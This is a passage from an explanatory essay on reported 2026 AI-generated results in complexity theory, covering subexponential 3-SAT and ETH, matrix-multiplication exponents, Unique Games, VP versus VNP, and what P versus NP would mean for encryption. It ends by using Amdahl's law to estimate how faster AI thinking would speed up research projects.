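Anthropic's algorithm works differently, and its structure explains why the crossover is so high. It turns the formula into K tables of numbers, in which every two tables share some bits, and combines them in several levels. Each additional level squares K and divides the exponent, measured per shared bit, by about √2. Squaring K doubles its logarithm, so the exponent shrinks only as 1/√log K, and making it ten times smaller requires raising K to the hundredth power. For general 3-SAT, the exponent has to fall to roughly a ten-thousandth before the algorithm beats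 earlier methods.

Better constants can't fix this. Majdoddin argues that no algorithm with the same grid structure could win on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables, although his calculation leaves out lower-order terms. His preprint is recent and he wrote it with Claude models, so the exact figures may be wrong. But the other analyses also find that the algorithm is useless at any size a computer could store. It is slower than brute force on anything the size of a cipher, so threatening encryption, which Geekweek suggests the discovery could eventually do, would require a very different algorithm.

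### What the refutation changes for other problems

Researchers had used ETH to argue that hundreds of other problems have no subexponential algorithm, and many of those arguments now fail. For example, the 3-SAT algorithm also gives subexponential algorithms for finding the smallest set of nodes that touches every link in a network and the largest set of nodes with no links between them.

*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) extends the gain much further, to nondeterministic Turing machines, which are imaginary computers that always guess right when they have a choice. If such a machine needs T steps, an ordinary computer that tries every sequence of guesses may need about 2^T or more. The paper shows that an ordinary computer can simulate the machine in subexponential time, with the same saving in the exponent as for 3-SAT.

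But the gain can disappear when translating a problem into a formula adds variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives examples in which the chosen nodes of a network must all be connected to each other. The natural way to express this as a formula takes about n log n variables for n nodes. The new bound then has an exponent of about n√(log n), which is worse than the exponent of n from trying every set of nodes. The paper leaves open whether a more compact translation exists.

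Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with a weaker conjecture, that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because n/√(log n) eventually exceeds n^c for every such c. Brunner and colleagues also prove that their conjecture is equivalent to one that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990. Many of the old hardness arguments still work under the weaker conjecture, but with slightly weaker conclusions.

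The new algorithms solve 3-SAT in only slightly less than exponential time, and there is still no known polynomial-time algorithm for it. Dias and Lima show that the simplest form of OpenAI's method can't run in polynomial time, because it takes at least 2^(c√n) steps, for some constant c, on most random formulas above a certain density. Their argument doesn't apply to the stronger forms of the method.

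### Matrix multiplication

The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. Strassen reduced the exponent to 2.81, and by 2026 others had lowered it to 2.371177. It can't be lower than 2, since the answer contains n² numbers. Before OpenAI's results, researchers often conjectured that the exponent could get as close to 2 as one likes, as Alman and Li (2026) mention.

In October OpenAI published a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4 (2.25) for matrices of complex numbers. The proof builds on efficient ways of multiplying polynomials. Several groups have since reworked it. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, give a version that works over every field, that is, every number system where one can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by anything except zero. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026)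 also gives a version for every field, in different mathematical language.

OpenAI's proof shows that suitable algorithms exist but doesn't construct them. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) constructs a scheme that multiplies matrices of one fixed size. It then applies the scheme to larger matrices, as Strassen's method does, by treating blocks of numbers as single entries. A large enough scheme brings the exponent as close to 2.25 as one likes. The upper bound looks solid because so much independent work supports it.

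On 24 November OpenAI announced that 2.25 is also the lowest possible exponent. It claims that any exact method needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, no matter how many additions and subtractions it uses. The claim applies to arithmetic circuits, which treat the matrix entries as variables and combine them using only the four basic operations.

The argument from OpenAI's model relies on a different task, checking several lists for repeated items. A network can do this by sorting each list and comparing neighbouring items. According to the argument, a faster way to multiply matrices would allow many such networks to be compressed into one too small for the task, which contradicts a known lower bound.

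This result is much less secure than the upper bound. The Lean proof covers only circuits without division, and nobody had announced an independent check when the Russian news report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) appeared on 25 November. Leaving out division probably matters little for real and complex numbers, because Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't reduce the number of multiplications needed for this kind of problem. A larger concern is that, according to Kasanmascheff, the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims the exponent is 2, which contradicts this result.

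If OpenAI is right, no AI will ever find an exact method of this kind with an exponent below 2.25. That limit would still leave plenty of room for practical improvements. To multiply two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, the textbook method needs a trillion multiplications, about 2,000 times the claimed minimum of 500 million. The October proof doesn't bring anyone closer to that minimum at realistic sizes. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's October results, notes that the proof gives no matrix size at which the method would be competitive.

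### The Fourier transform

The Fourier transform, which phones and medical scanners use, breaks a signal into its component frequencies. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about n log n steps for a signal with n measurements. OpenAI's October release included an algorithm that lowers the exponent on log n from 1 to very slightly below 1. For a million measurements, this saves far less than a billionth of the steps.

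In its second paper of 24 November, OpenAI claims a faster algorithm for the transform and a limit on how efficient any circuit for it can be. The possible gain at practical sizes is modest, because log n is already small. If the time fell from n log n to n√(log n), for example, the transform of a million measurements would run about 4.5 times faster before any overhead, and a constant factor five times larger in the new algorithm would cancel that gain.

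### Does it matter that the algorithms are impractical?

Nobody has reported a practical speedup from any of these changes in growth rate. By that measure, AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule has been more useful than all of them, although it didn't change any well-known exponent.

Aaronson replied to this criticism on 9 October, before the ETH result. He knew of no direct practical use for the October results, but he argued that people who keep repeating this point misunderstand how mathematics progresses and how it eventually leads to advances in science and technology. He expects mathematicians to do many new things with the new ideas once they understand them, including some practical things.

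Linear programming is a good precedent for his view. Five years after Khachiyan's slow method, Karmarkar published one that led to fast software. The 3SUM result is also encouraging, since other researchers needed only six weeks to find an algorithm that avoids matrix multiplication. A better growth rate at least proves that the old barrier was not a mathematical limit, so a practical method is worth looking for.

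The first practical gain from the 3-SAT algorithm would require a new structure, and there is no guarantee that one exists. Factoring methods, by contrast, improved in steps that were each useful at sizes people cared about. Williams told AFP that the result was still theoretical but opened up the possibility of much more efficient computing in a wide range of settings. Impagliazzo expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside his field. They can both be right because Williams was talking about algorithms that nobody has found yet.

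## P versus NP and the hardness proofs found by AI models

The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 take only slightly less than exponential time. An AI running on conventional computers could go much further and solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time only if P = NP. In that case, a suitable algorithm exists and an AI might find it.

Only a proof can settle whether P equals NP. If an AI company released a program that quickly solved every 3-SAT formula anyone tried, the program could still take exponential time on others. Decades of failure to find a fast algorithm don't prove that none exists, as the 3SUM result showed. A proof that P = NP would probably consist of an algorithm and an argument that it always works in polynomial time. The proof could instead show that such an algorithm exists without describing it. Levin's universal search would then find satisfying assignments in polynomial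 time, but with a constant factor too large for practical use.

### Why a proof has been so hard

A proof that P ≠ NP must rule out every polynomial-time algorithm, including ones that don't resemble a search. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives an example involving cliques, which are sets of nodes in a network that are all linked to each other. Deciding whether a network has a clique of a given size is NP-complete. A program might compute the network's eigenvalues (numbers derived from its table of links), compare the ones at prime-numbered positions, and report a clique if two of them differ by enough. This method doesn't work, but a proof must exclude it and infinitely many other strange methods.

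A commenter on the post objected that Turing also ruled out infinitely many programs in a short proof. But Turing's proof and the proof of the time hierarchy theorem don't depend on how the other program works internally. They only run it, or suppose that it runs, and then do the opposite of what it outputs. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that arguments of this kind can't settle P versus NP.

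Their reasoning is easier to follow with an imaginary device that instantly gives any program the winner from a given position in n-by-n chess. The time hierarchy theorem still holds for computers with this device, because a program that simulates another can use the device whenever the simulated program would. If the same style of argument proved that P ≠ NP, it would prove it for these computers too, but for them P = NP. A search through all candidate solutions takes exponential time, even if the program computes the device's answers itself. Chess on large boards is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time, so a program can translate the whole search into a single position and use the device to find the winner.

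With other devices, P ≠ NP. With one of them, a program has to find a marked item among 2^n items and can check only one item at a time. So these methods can't prove P = NP either. Theorists call this obstacle relativization.

Circuits seemed to offer a way around this obstacle. A circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates for inputs of one fixed length, and researchers can analyze its structure instead of only running it. Every polynomial-time program has equivalent circuits with polynomially many gates, so proving that 3-SAT needs more would prove P ≠ NP. Fortnow (2009), in *The Status of the P versus NP Problem*, recalls that when he started graduate school in the mid-1980s, many people expected this approach to succeed soon.

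This approach did succeed for circuits with a fixed number of layers, which need more than polynomially many gates to compute parity (whether the number of 1s in the input is odd). If we fix most of the input bits in the right way, the output of a small, shallow circuit no longer depends on the rest, but parity still depends on every remaining bit. There has been very little progress on circuits with no depth limit. In 2022 Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang raised the best proven lower bound for an explicitly described function to about 3.1n gates, where n is the number of input bits. Proving P ≠ NP this way requires a lower bound that exceeds every power of n.

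In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found a reason for the lack of progress. The parity proof relies on a property that most functions have but small, shallow circuits lack, and a computer can test for it fairly quickly from a full table of the function's outputs. A similar property that separated most functions from all small circuits would also detect pseudorandom functions, which small circuits compute but whose outputs are meant to look random. If the pseudorandom functions used in cryptography are as secure as cryptographers believe, no such property exists. Aaronson says a proof of this type would "bite its own tail", because proving hardness would produce a fast algorithm for a problem that was supposed to be hard.

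Both results rule out certain methods of proof, but P ≠ NP may well have a proof that uses none of them. The commenter who brought up Turing's proof suggests that the shortest proof may combine ideas from three or four distant areas of mathematics, and that perhaps nobody is an expert in all of them, in which case an AI would have an advantage.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

OpenAI's October release included a proof of a conjecture that Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It is about simple equations in clock arithmetic, where numbers start again from 0 after reaching a prime p. Take p = 7 and the equations

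x − y = 1, y − z = 1, x − z = 2

These are easy to solve. If we set z to 0, the second equation gives y = 1 and the first gives x = 2, and these values also satisfy the third. If we change the third equation to x − z = 3, at most two of the three can hold.

The same method solves any large system whose equations can all hold at once. It stops working if even 1 percent of the equations have to fail, because we don't know which ones. If the failing equations are scattered at random, a chain of 100 equations will contain at least one about 63 percent of the time, and every value after it will be wrong. The Unique Games Conjecture, in the version that Aaronson reproduces from a lecture abstract, is that for large enough p, it is NP-hard to find values that satisfy even 1 percent of the equations when some choice satisfies 99 percent.

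The conjecture matters because other researchers had already derived many limits on approximation from it. One concerns the Max-Cut problem, which is to split the nodes of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. In the 1990s, Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees, on average, about 87.8 percent of the maximum number of links between the groups. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing more than about 94.1 percent is NP-hard. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, guaranteeing 88 percent is also NP-hard. OpenAI's paper also proves the optimal limits for Max-Cut and related problems directly, according to the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, whom Aaronson quotes.

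The result has a Lean proof, but on 7 October Aaronson, who is married to Moshkovitz, wrote that apparently no human had yet understood the argument. By 30 October Moshkovitz had studied it closely with Khot, Håstad, Dor Minzer and others, and had given two talks on it. She traces the main innovation to a new error-correcting code. The title of her next lecture still ended in "Proved (!!?)", but the result is probably right, because it has a formal proof and several leading specialists are working on the argument.

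The proof doesn't settle P versus NP, because NP-hardness measures a problem's difficulty relative to other problems. It translates NP-complete problems into systems of equations, so a fast algorithm for the equations would also solve the NP-complete problems. All of these problems are easy if P = NP, but if P ≠ NP, no AI can guarantee 88 percent on every Max-Cut instance in polynomial time. This is another worst-case result, so an AI could still do much better on the networks that people actually want to split.

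### VP and VNP

On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. VP and VNP are algebraic counterparts of P and NP. The standard example compares the determinant and the permanent, which look almost the same. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 13 rows and columns, each formula has over six billion terms, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

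Subtracting a multiple of one row from another doesn't change a table's determinant, so we can compute it quickly by creating zeros until only one product remains. For example, the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has determinant 4 − 6 = −2. If we subtract three times the first row from the second, the second row becomes (0, −2), and the determinant is just 1 × (−2) = −2. This shortcut doesn't work for the permanent, which is 4 + 6 = 10 for the original table but −2 for the new one. For a 13-by-13 table, the shortcut finds the determinant with fewer than a thousand multiplications and divisions. The best known general methods for the permanent need roughly 100,000 steps, and that number about doubles with each additional row and column.

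VP consists of the families of polynomials, such as the determinant, that have polynomial degree and that circuits can compute with polynomially many additions and multiplications. VNP also includes sums of exponentially many terms that are easy to compute one by one, such as the permanent. Anthropic's paper claims that no circuits of polynomial size compute the permanent. According to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*, the paper claims the same, over every field, for a polynomial that adds up all round trips through a network. It reportedly extends both claims to circuits that only approximate these polynomials. The second polynomial is needed because plus and minus are the same in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, which makes the permanent as easy to compute as the determinant.

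Both companies published Lean proofs, and Anthropic's runs to about 73,000 lines. Root.cz (2026) reports that three independently written checkers have accepted it. But Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation, which NDTV quotes, that "No human mathematician has checked the proof." RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that the two companies' proofs take partly different approaches. Two different proofs that both pass formal checks make an error in the main result unlikely, as long as the formal statements match the conjecture.

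A gap between VP and VNP doesn't imply one between P and NP. In a table with a row for each worker, a column for each job, and a 1 where the worker can do the job and a 0 elsewhere, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job. Computing it is hard in general, but a program can decide in polynomial time whether any such way exists. NP problems only require deciding whether a solution exists, so the difficulty of counting solutions doesn't show that NP problems are hard. The claimed limit also applies only to circuits that add and multiply whole numbers or other algebraic quantities, while an ordinary program can look at their individual digits.

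Peter Bürgisser showed that if VP equalled VNP over the complex numbers, every NP problem would have polynomial-size circuits, assuming a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone trying to prove P ≠ NP through circuits would therefore also have had to establish VP ≠ VNP. The November proofs complete this step, but nobody knows how many more remain.

### How theorists' judgements have changed

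In *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, Aaronson defended the majority view that P ≠ NP against outsiders who consider it a dogma, but acknowledged that Dick Lipton, an accomplished theorist, was agnostic. In his 2017 survey *P ?= NP*, Aaronson also called it reasonable to conjecture that P ≠ NP is provable.

On 10 June 2026 Fortnow predicted that P versus NP would not be settled in his lifetime by "man or machine, separately or working together". He saw no viable approach and said that for every mathematical proof by AI there were hundreds of problems on which AI had made no progress. He also saw a huge gap between the combinatorial problems AI had solved and the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous open questions that includes P versus NP.

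Some of Fortnow's reasons now look weaker. In October, by Aaronson's account, OpenAI's model solved about 370 of the roughly 4,000 open problems the company tried. On 20 November, according to Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026), an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, produced with Claude's help. That proof still needs independent review. Fortnow had also complained that he couldn't get an AI to write a Lean proof of even a trivial fact about P, but AI models have since written Lean proofs of major results in complexity theory. However, P ≠ NP was not on OpenAI's October list, and Aaronson assumed the company had tried to prove it.

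After ETH was refuted in late October, Ryan Williams reportedly said that computer scientists should give more weight to the possibility that P = NP. This report is second-hand, from a summary by Claude that Twyman reproduces in *Another AI Breakthrough*. According to the same summary, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks P probably still doesn't equal NP.

A simple argument supports Williams's reported view. P = NP would imply that ETH is false, so learning that ETH is false should make P = NP more likely. Suppose someone had put the probability of P = NP at 3 percent and the probability that ETH was false at 20 percent. If they learned only that ETH is false, their probability for P = NP would rise to 3/20, or 15 percent. If they had already put the probability that ETH was false at 60 percent, it would rise to only 5 percent. The actual shift should be much smaller than these figures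 suggest, because we also learned that the new algorithms barely beat exponential time, which we might also expect if P ≠ NP. As Fortnow noted on 28 October, they give nothing new for Subset Sum or the travelling salesman problem. Extending subexponential time to all of NP would require 3-SAT algorithms faster than 2^(n^c) for every fixed c above zero, and the October results come nowhere near that.

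Root.cz reports that in late November, after the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far away. *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI* gives a similar account. This is compatible with what Williams reportedly said, because Williams was talking about which answer is true, and Aaronson about how soon someone might prove the answer most theorists expect. Someone could come to think P = NP is slightly more likely and still expect a proof of P ≠ NP sooner than before.

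Aaronson's judgement conflicts with Fortnow's. One reason to take Aaronson's seriously is that several of the November results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, according to Root.cz, and in June Fortnow had listed algebraic geometry among the approaches that were stuck. Varun Kanade of Oxford, who is more cautious, thinks the results may bring researchers closer to settling P versus NP but that doing so will probably take new approaches, according to RBC-Ukraine.

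Fortnow suggested starting with two problems that he thought should be vastly easier than P ≠ NP, though he expected attempts on them to fail too. One is to show that SAT has no algorithm that takes about n² steps. The other is to show that any polynomial-time algorithm that uses random choices can be replaced by a subexponential one that doesn't. If an AI model proved either, that would be a better reason than a proof of VP ≠ VNP to expect a proof of P ≠ NP soon, because both problems concern ordinary programs and not just algebraic circuits.

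### If P = NP and the algorithm is fast

In 1995 Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, depending on how hard NP problems are. These worlds are useful here because encryption needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical outputs.

| World | What is true there | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something nearly as good | Almost all of it fails |
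| Heuristica | P ≠ NP, but hard instances are so rare that nobody can easily find them | Almost all of it fails |
| Pessiland | Typical instances can be hard, but there are no one-way functions | Almost all of it fails |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption is impossible | Works between people who already share a secret key |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption is possible | Works even between strangers |

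In Algorithmica, an AI with a fast algorithm could find the best schedule or chip layout and also prove that no better one exists. It could prove any theorem that has a reasonably short proof. It could search for the smallest circuit that fits a set of data, which would make it much better at designing other AI systems. It still couldn't solve n-by-n chess in polynomial time, decide the halting problem, or learn the result of an experiment that nobody had run.

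Ciphers and digital signatures would fail, and longer keys would help far less than they do now. Today one extra bit doubles the work of an attacker who tries every key. Against an attack that takes n³ steps, doubling the length of the key would multiply the attacker's work by only eight. One exception is the one-time pad, which combines a message with a random key of the same length that is never reused. Without the key, every message of that length is equally possible, so no algorithm can determine which one was sent.

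### If P = NP and the algorithm is useless

A polynomial-time algorithm can still be far too slow. Suppose breaking a cipher amounts to solving a 3-SAT formula with n = 100,000 variables. An algorithm that takes n² steps would need 10 billion steps, or ten seconds at a billion steps per second. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰ steps would need 10⁵⁰, which would take about 3 × 10²⁴ years even at a billion billion steps per second. If a proof that P = NP gave no algorithm except Levin's search, that algorithm would be even less practical.

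In this case, the proof would not immediately let an AI do anything new. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, told Axios that almost all cryptography would become "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice". But P ≠ NP would no longer be a reason to expect the search for faster attacks to fail, and AI models could search intensively. A better method soon followed Khachiyan's in linear programming, so banks and governments would be unwise to count on a long delay.

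### If P ≠ NP

A proof of P ≠ NP would rule out a fast, exact and fully general algorithm, but this might hardly matter, depending on which of the other four worlds we live in. In Heuristica, an AI could solve almost every instance that came up, and encryption would be no safer than in Algorithmica. Pessiland is the worst combination, because many ordinary problems stay hard but cryptographers can't use that hardness. Fortnow's Optiland is a version of Cryptomania in which the useful instances happen to be easy.

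An AI could also break particular kinds of encryption without settling P versus NP. A fast factoring method, for example, would break RSA even in Cryptomania, and people would have to switch to encryption based on other problems.

Rumours of such a method circulated in November. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reports that Aaronson wrote of hearing "many, many rumours" that one or both of the laboratories could factor large numbers quickly. He cautioned that these were only rumours, and that what he considered almost certain fell far short of this. On 25 November he wrote that he was virtually certain the laboratories had results that would break some encryption now in use, though he didn't know which. Two days later, he said they would soon publish an important theoretical advance in code-breaking that posed no imminent danger to deployed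 systems. That week Google published a new factoring algorithm, which Aaronson considers theoretically important but of no practical use for breaking encryption. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a practical attack on RSA.

If someone broke widely used public-key encryption, replacing it would take time. Governments and businesses are already moving to new methods because future quantum computers could break it using Shor's algorithm. Experts told Axios that many organisations don't know which cryptographic algorithms they use, and that some would have to replace physical equipment.

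## What a tenfold speedup of thinking does to a research project

Even if nobody finds another algorithm with a better growth rate, AI could speed up research by a constant factor. How much sooner a project finishes depends on the kind of speedup and on how long the researchers wait for computers, laboratories and committees.

### Faster minds, more minds and better choices

A "tenfold speedup" can mean that each mind thinks ten times faster, that there are ten times as many minds, or that each mind is better at choosing what to try. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things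 that other animals can't. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares these to a baker baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

At ten times human speed, a mind could do four years of pure thinking in about five months, but a four-week laboratory test would still take four weeks and would feel like 40. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's more extreme example of a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human brain. He wrote that it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon and that a dropped teacup would seem to fall for several hours, though a one-metre drop would seem to last about 75 minutes.

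One worker who is ten times faster has advantages over ten workers. Someone who thinks and types ten times faster can find a fact online in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would be only a little faster than one, according to the reading guide. In a proof where each step depends on the one before, nine of the ten may have nothing to do. Ten people also have to keep each other informed, and there are 45 pairs of them who might need to talk. One fast mind avoids these problems because it can do all ten workers' tasks in turn. The ten do better only if they know different things or approach the problem differently.

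Copies of an AI could coordinate more easily than people by sharing memories and communicating at very high speed, according to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026). The report leaves open whether near-identical copies would gain as much from teamwork as a group of different specialists would.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, roughly estimates how adding researchers at an AI company compares with speeding them up. It treats having k times as many researchers as equivalent to a speedup of k^0.7 when a company grows from 800 to 4,000 researchers, and k^0.3 when it grows from 4,000 to 200,000. With these exponents, which are guesses, ten times as many researchers would be equivalent to a speedup of about 5 times at the first rate and about 2 times at the second.

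Better choices save time by reducing the number of tests. Suppose a chemist tests one compound a month and each has a 2 percent chance of working. She needs 50 tests on average, which take a little over four years. If she could pick compounds with a 20 percent chance, she would need only five tests on average. That would cut her waiting time tenfold, to five months, which faster thinking alone could not do. But this kind of gain has a limit. A chemist whose choices already work half the time needs two tests on average, so perfect choices would only halve the number.

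### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, was sceptical of machines that combined many processors. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40 percent of the instructions in typical programs were "housekeeping" that managed data and apparently had to run one after another. He thought a specialised machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its original size. He concluded that housekeeping alone would limit the gain from parallel processing to a factor of five to seven.

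His paper contains no equations, but the rule that now bears his name takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, a share f of which is thinking, and thinking becomes s times faster. The thinking now takes f/s, and everything else still takes 1 − f. The new total is therefore

(1 − f) + f/s

and the speedup of the whole project is 1 divided by this. If half the project is thinking and s is 10, the new total is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, so the project goes 1/0.55, or about 1.8, times faster. As s grows, f/s shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − f), which is 2 in this case.

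| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If thinking takes up half of a project's time, a tenfold speedup of thinking nearly halves the total. A second tenfold speedup saves little more time, because thinking is then only 9 percent of what remains. But if thinking takes up 99 percent of the original time, the second speedup makes the project more than five times faster again. People who disagree about how much superhuman speed would achieve may therefore be disagreeing about whether thinking is 90 or 99 percent of the work.

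The rule also applies outside computing, but the shares must be shares of time, as *The performance wall of parallelized sequential computing* (2019) points out. In a research project, thinking's share is the fraction of calendar time during which everything else has to wait for it. If a scientist drafts her paper while an experiment is running, drafting it ten times faster doesn't finish the project any sooner.

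### A one-year battery project

Suppose a team is looking for a new electrolyte, the liquid that carries charge inside a battery, to make batteries last longer. The researchers read for 6 weeks, design candidate liquids for 12 weeks and run computer simulations for 4 weeks. A safety committee then takes 6 weeks to approve the laboratory work. The team then runs four rounds of tests, each with 4 weeks of building and testing batteries and 2 weeks of working out what the results mean and what to try next. The project takes 52 weeks, and the team spends half of that time thinking, which here means reading, designing and interpreting results.

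| Stage | Weeks at ordinary speed | Thinking 10 times faster, same plan | Thinking 10 times faster, new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Designing candidates | 12 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Computer simulations | 4 | 4 | 4, during the approval |
| Extra analysis | none | none | 2, during the approval |
| Safety approval | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Laboratory tests | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Interpreting results | 8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
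| **Total** | **52** | **28.6** | **16.2** |
| **Speedup** | | **1.8** | **3.2** |

With the same plan, the faster thinkers save 23.4 weeks. Ten times as many researchers at ordinary speed would save less. The project would take 31.2 weeks if this larger team got through the thinking five times faster, and 39 weeks if only twice as fast. A team of the original size and speed would finish in 40 weeks if it chose well enough to need two rounds of tests instead of four.

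### When faster thinkers change the plan

The last column of the table shows why Amdahl's law can be too pessimistic. In the new plan, the committee approves a range of liquids in advance, so the simulations can run during the six-week wait. The team uses the other two weeks for an analysis that would take 20 weeks at ordinary speed. That analysis lets them choose liquids so well that two rounds of tests are enough.

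The project is now 3.2 times faster than the original, although Amdahl's law seemed to limit the speedup to a factor of 2. That limit applied only to the old plan. Under the new plan, even infinitely fast thinkers would need 14 weeks, so the maximum speedup is a factor of 3.7.

The extra analysis saves time only for the faster team. A team working at ordinary speed could also run its simulations during the approval, and would then finish in 48 weeks. If it added the 20-week analysis to skip two rounds of tests, it would need 54 weeks. As thinking gets faster, researchers can do much more of it to avoid a slow experiment. But part of the faster team's gain comes from running simulations during the approval, which doesn't require AI. Compared with a human team that does the same and takes 48 weeks, the faster team is 3.0 times as fast.

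The team could also save time by running all the tests at once. In the original plan, though, the results of each round determine what the team tests next, so it would have to prepare for every outcome. With three possibilities each time, four rounds would require 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 sets of tests instead of four. With enough equipment, and with the simulations running during the approval, the fast thinkers could finish in 12.6 weeks. But they would need ten times as many batteries, and each further round would roughly triple the number. It would likely be much cheaper to rule out most of the possibilities beforehand through good analysis.

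Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, made the more general objection that people usually use a more powerful computer to solve a larger problem in the same time, rather than the same problem in less time. At Sandia National Laboratories, he and his colleagues ran three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. The part that had to run in sequence took 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the time, so for a problem of fixed size, Amdahl's formula would allow a speedup of about 110 to 200. When they enlarged the problems to suit the machine, they got speedups of 1,016 to 1,021, because the sequential part hardly grew.

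If the battery team likewise kept the project at a year and did ten times as much thinking, it would do work that would have taken 286 weeks at ordinary speed, or 5.5 times as much as before. This figure measures thinking, and nobody knows how much better the battery would be. Sandia used its extra computation for more detailed simulations, which didn't lengthen the sequential part. But battery researchers who come up with ten times as many promising liquids will want to test more of them, which will lengthen the slow part of the project.

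### Will better thinking remove the bottlenecks?

Whether faster thinkers can get around a delay depends on its cause. The committee may need only one day of the six weeks to read the application, which sits unread the rest of the time. If the team found an early sign of wear that reliably predicted how long a battery would last, the four-week tests might shrink to one week. Amdahl himself acknowledged that engineers had overcome one bottleneck after another in single-processor computers. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that more capable AI systems may need fewer experiments in AI research because they form better hypotheses.

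But some delays come from the physical world. Genewein and colleagues mention the speed of chemical reactions, the time it takes to move heavy objects, and systems, such as living organisms, that nobody can simulate precisely enough. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of a drug whose effects appear only over decades of use. A more intelligent researcher can't observe these effects sooner, but might find a faster substitute for some of the evidence.

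Greenblatt and Lifland argue that thinking matters a great deal even when the computing budget is fixed. They imagine three AI companies with the same total computing. NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers and a year to work. SlowCorp has only 800, none of them better than average, and a week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 researchers, all as good as the world's best, who think 50 times faster and so do 50 years of thinking in the year. Greenblatt and Lifland expect that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. They reason that if losing so much thinking is that harmful, gaining a similar amount should help about as much. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would improve its algorithms about 20 times faster than NormalCorp.

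By Amdahl's law, a factor of 20 is possible only if NormalCorp spends no more than 5 percent of its time on things that faster researchers can't speed up or avoid. The argument also assumes that more thinking would help as much as less thinking would hurt, which may not be true. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a wheat farm, which would grow far less wheat with a hundredth of the water but hardly any more with a hundred times as much, because it would run out of land. They doubt that AI research is like this, since the computing used for it grew more than ten-millionfold between 2012 and 2025 and kept producing progress. But the number of researchers also grew over those years, and they had time to adapt their methods. A sudden, large increase in thinking with no additional computing would be different, so Greenblatt and Lifland's prediction for SlowCorp is more convincing than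 the one for AutomatedCorp.

### New bottlenecks

Speeding up one stage can overload the next. At Anthropic, where Claude now writes most of the code, people can't review it as fast as it arrives, and employees have far more new ideas than the company can pursue. The company's model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and the difficulty now is repairing them fast enough. AI may partly relieve the bottlenecks it creates. Anthropic has started using Claude to review code as well, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

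Once the thinking is fast, even light checking by people can take up much of the remaining time. Suppose people spend one hour checking every piece of AI work that would have taken a person ten hours. In the battery project, the AI would do 26 weeks of thinking in 2.6 weeks, and the checking would take another 2.6. The thinking would be only five times faster overall, and even an infinitely fast AI couldn't make it more than ten times faster.

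*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the part of a job that is too new for AI agents to handle without human judgement. If that part takes up 10 percent of the time, no number of agents can make the job more than ten times faster, although they can take on more routine jobs at once. This result comes from a mathematical model, and the simulations only illustrate the model's assumptions. The human share may shrink. Anthropic suggests that AI systems might learn to judge which research problems matter, as they have learned other skills they once lacked.

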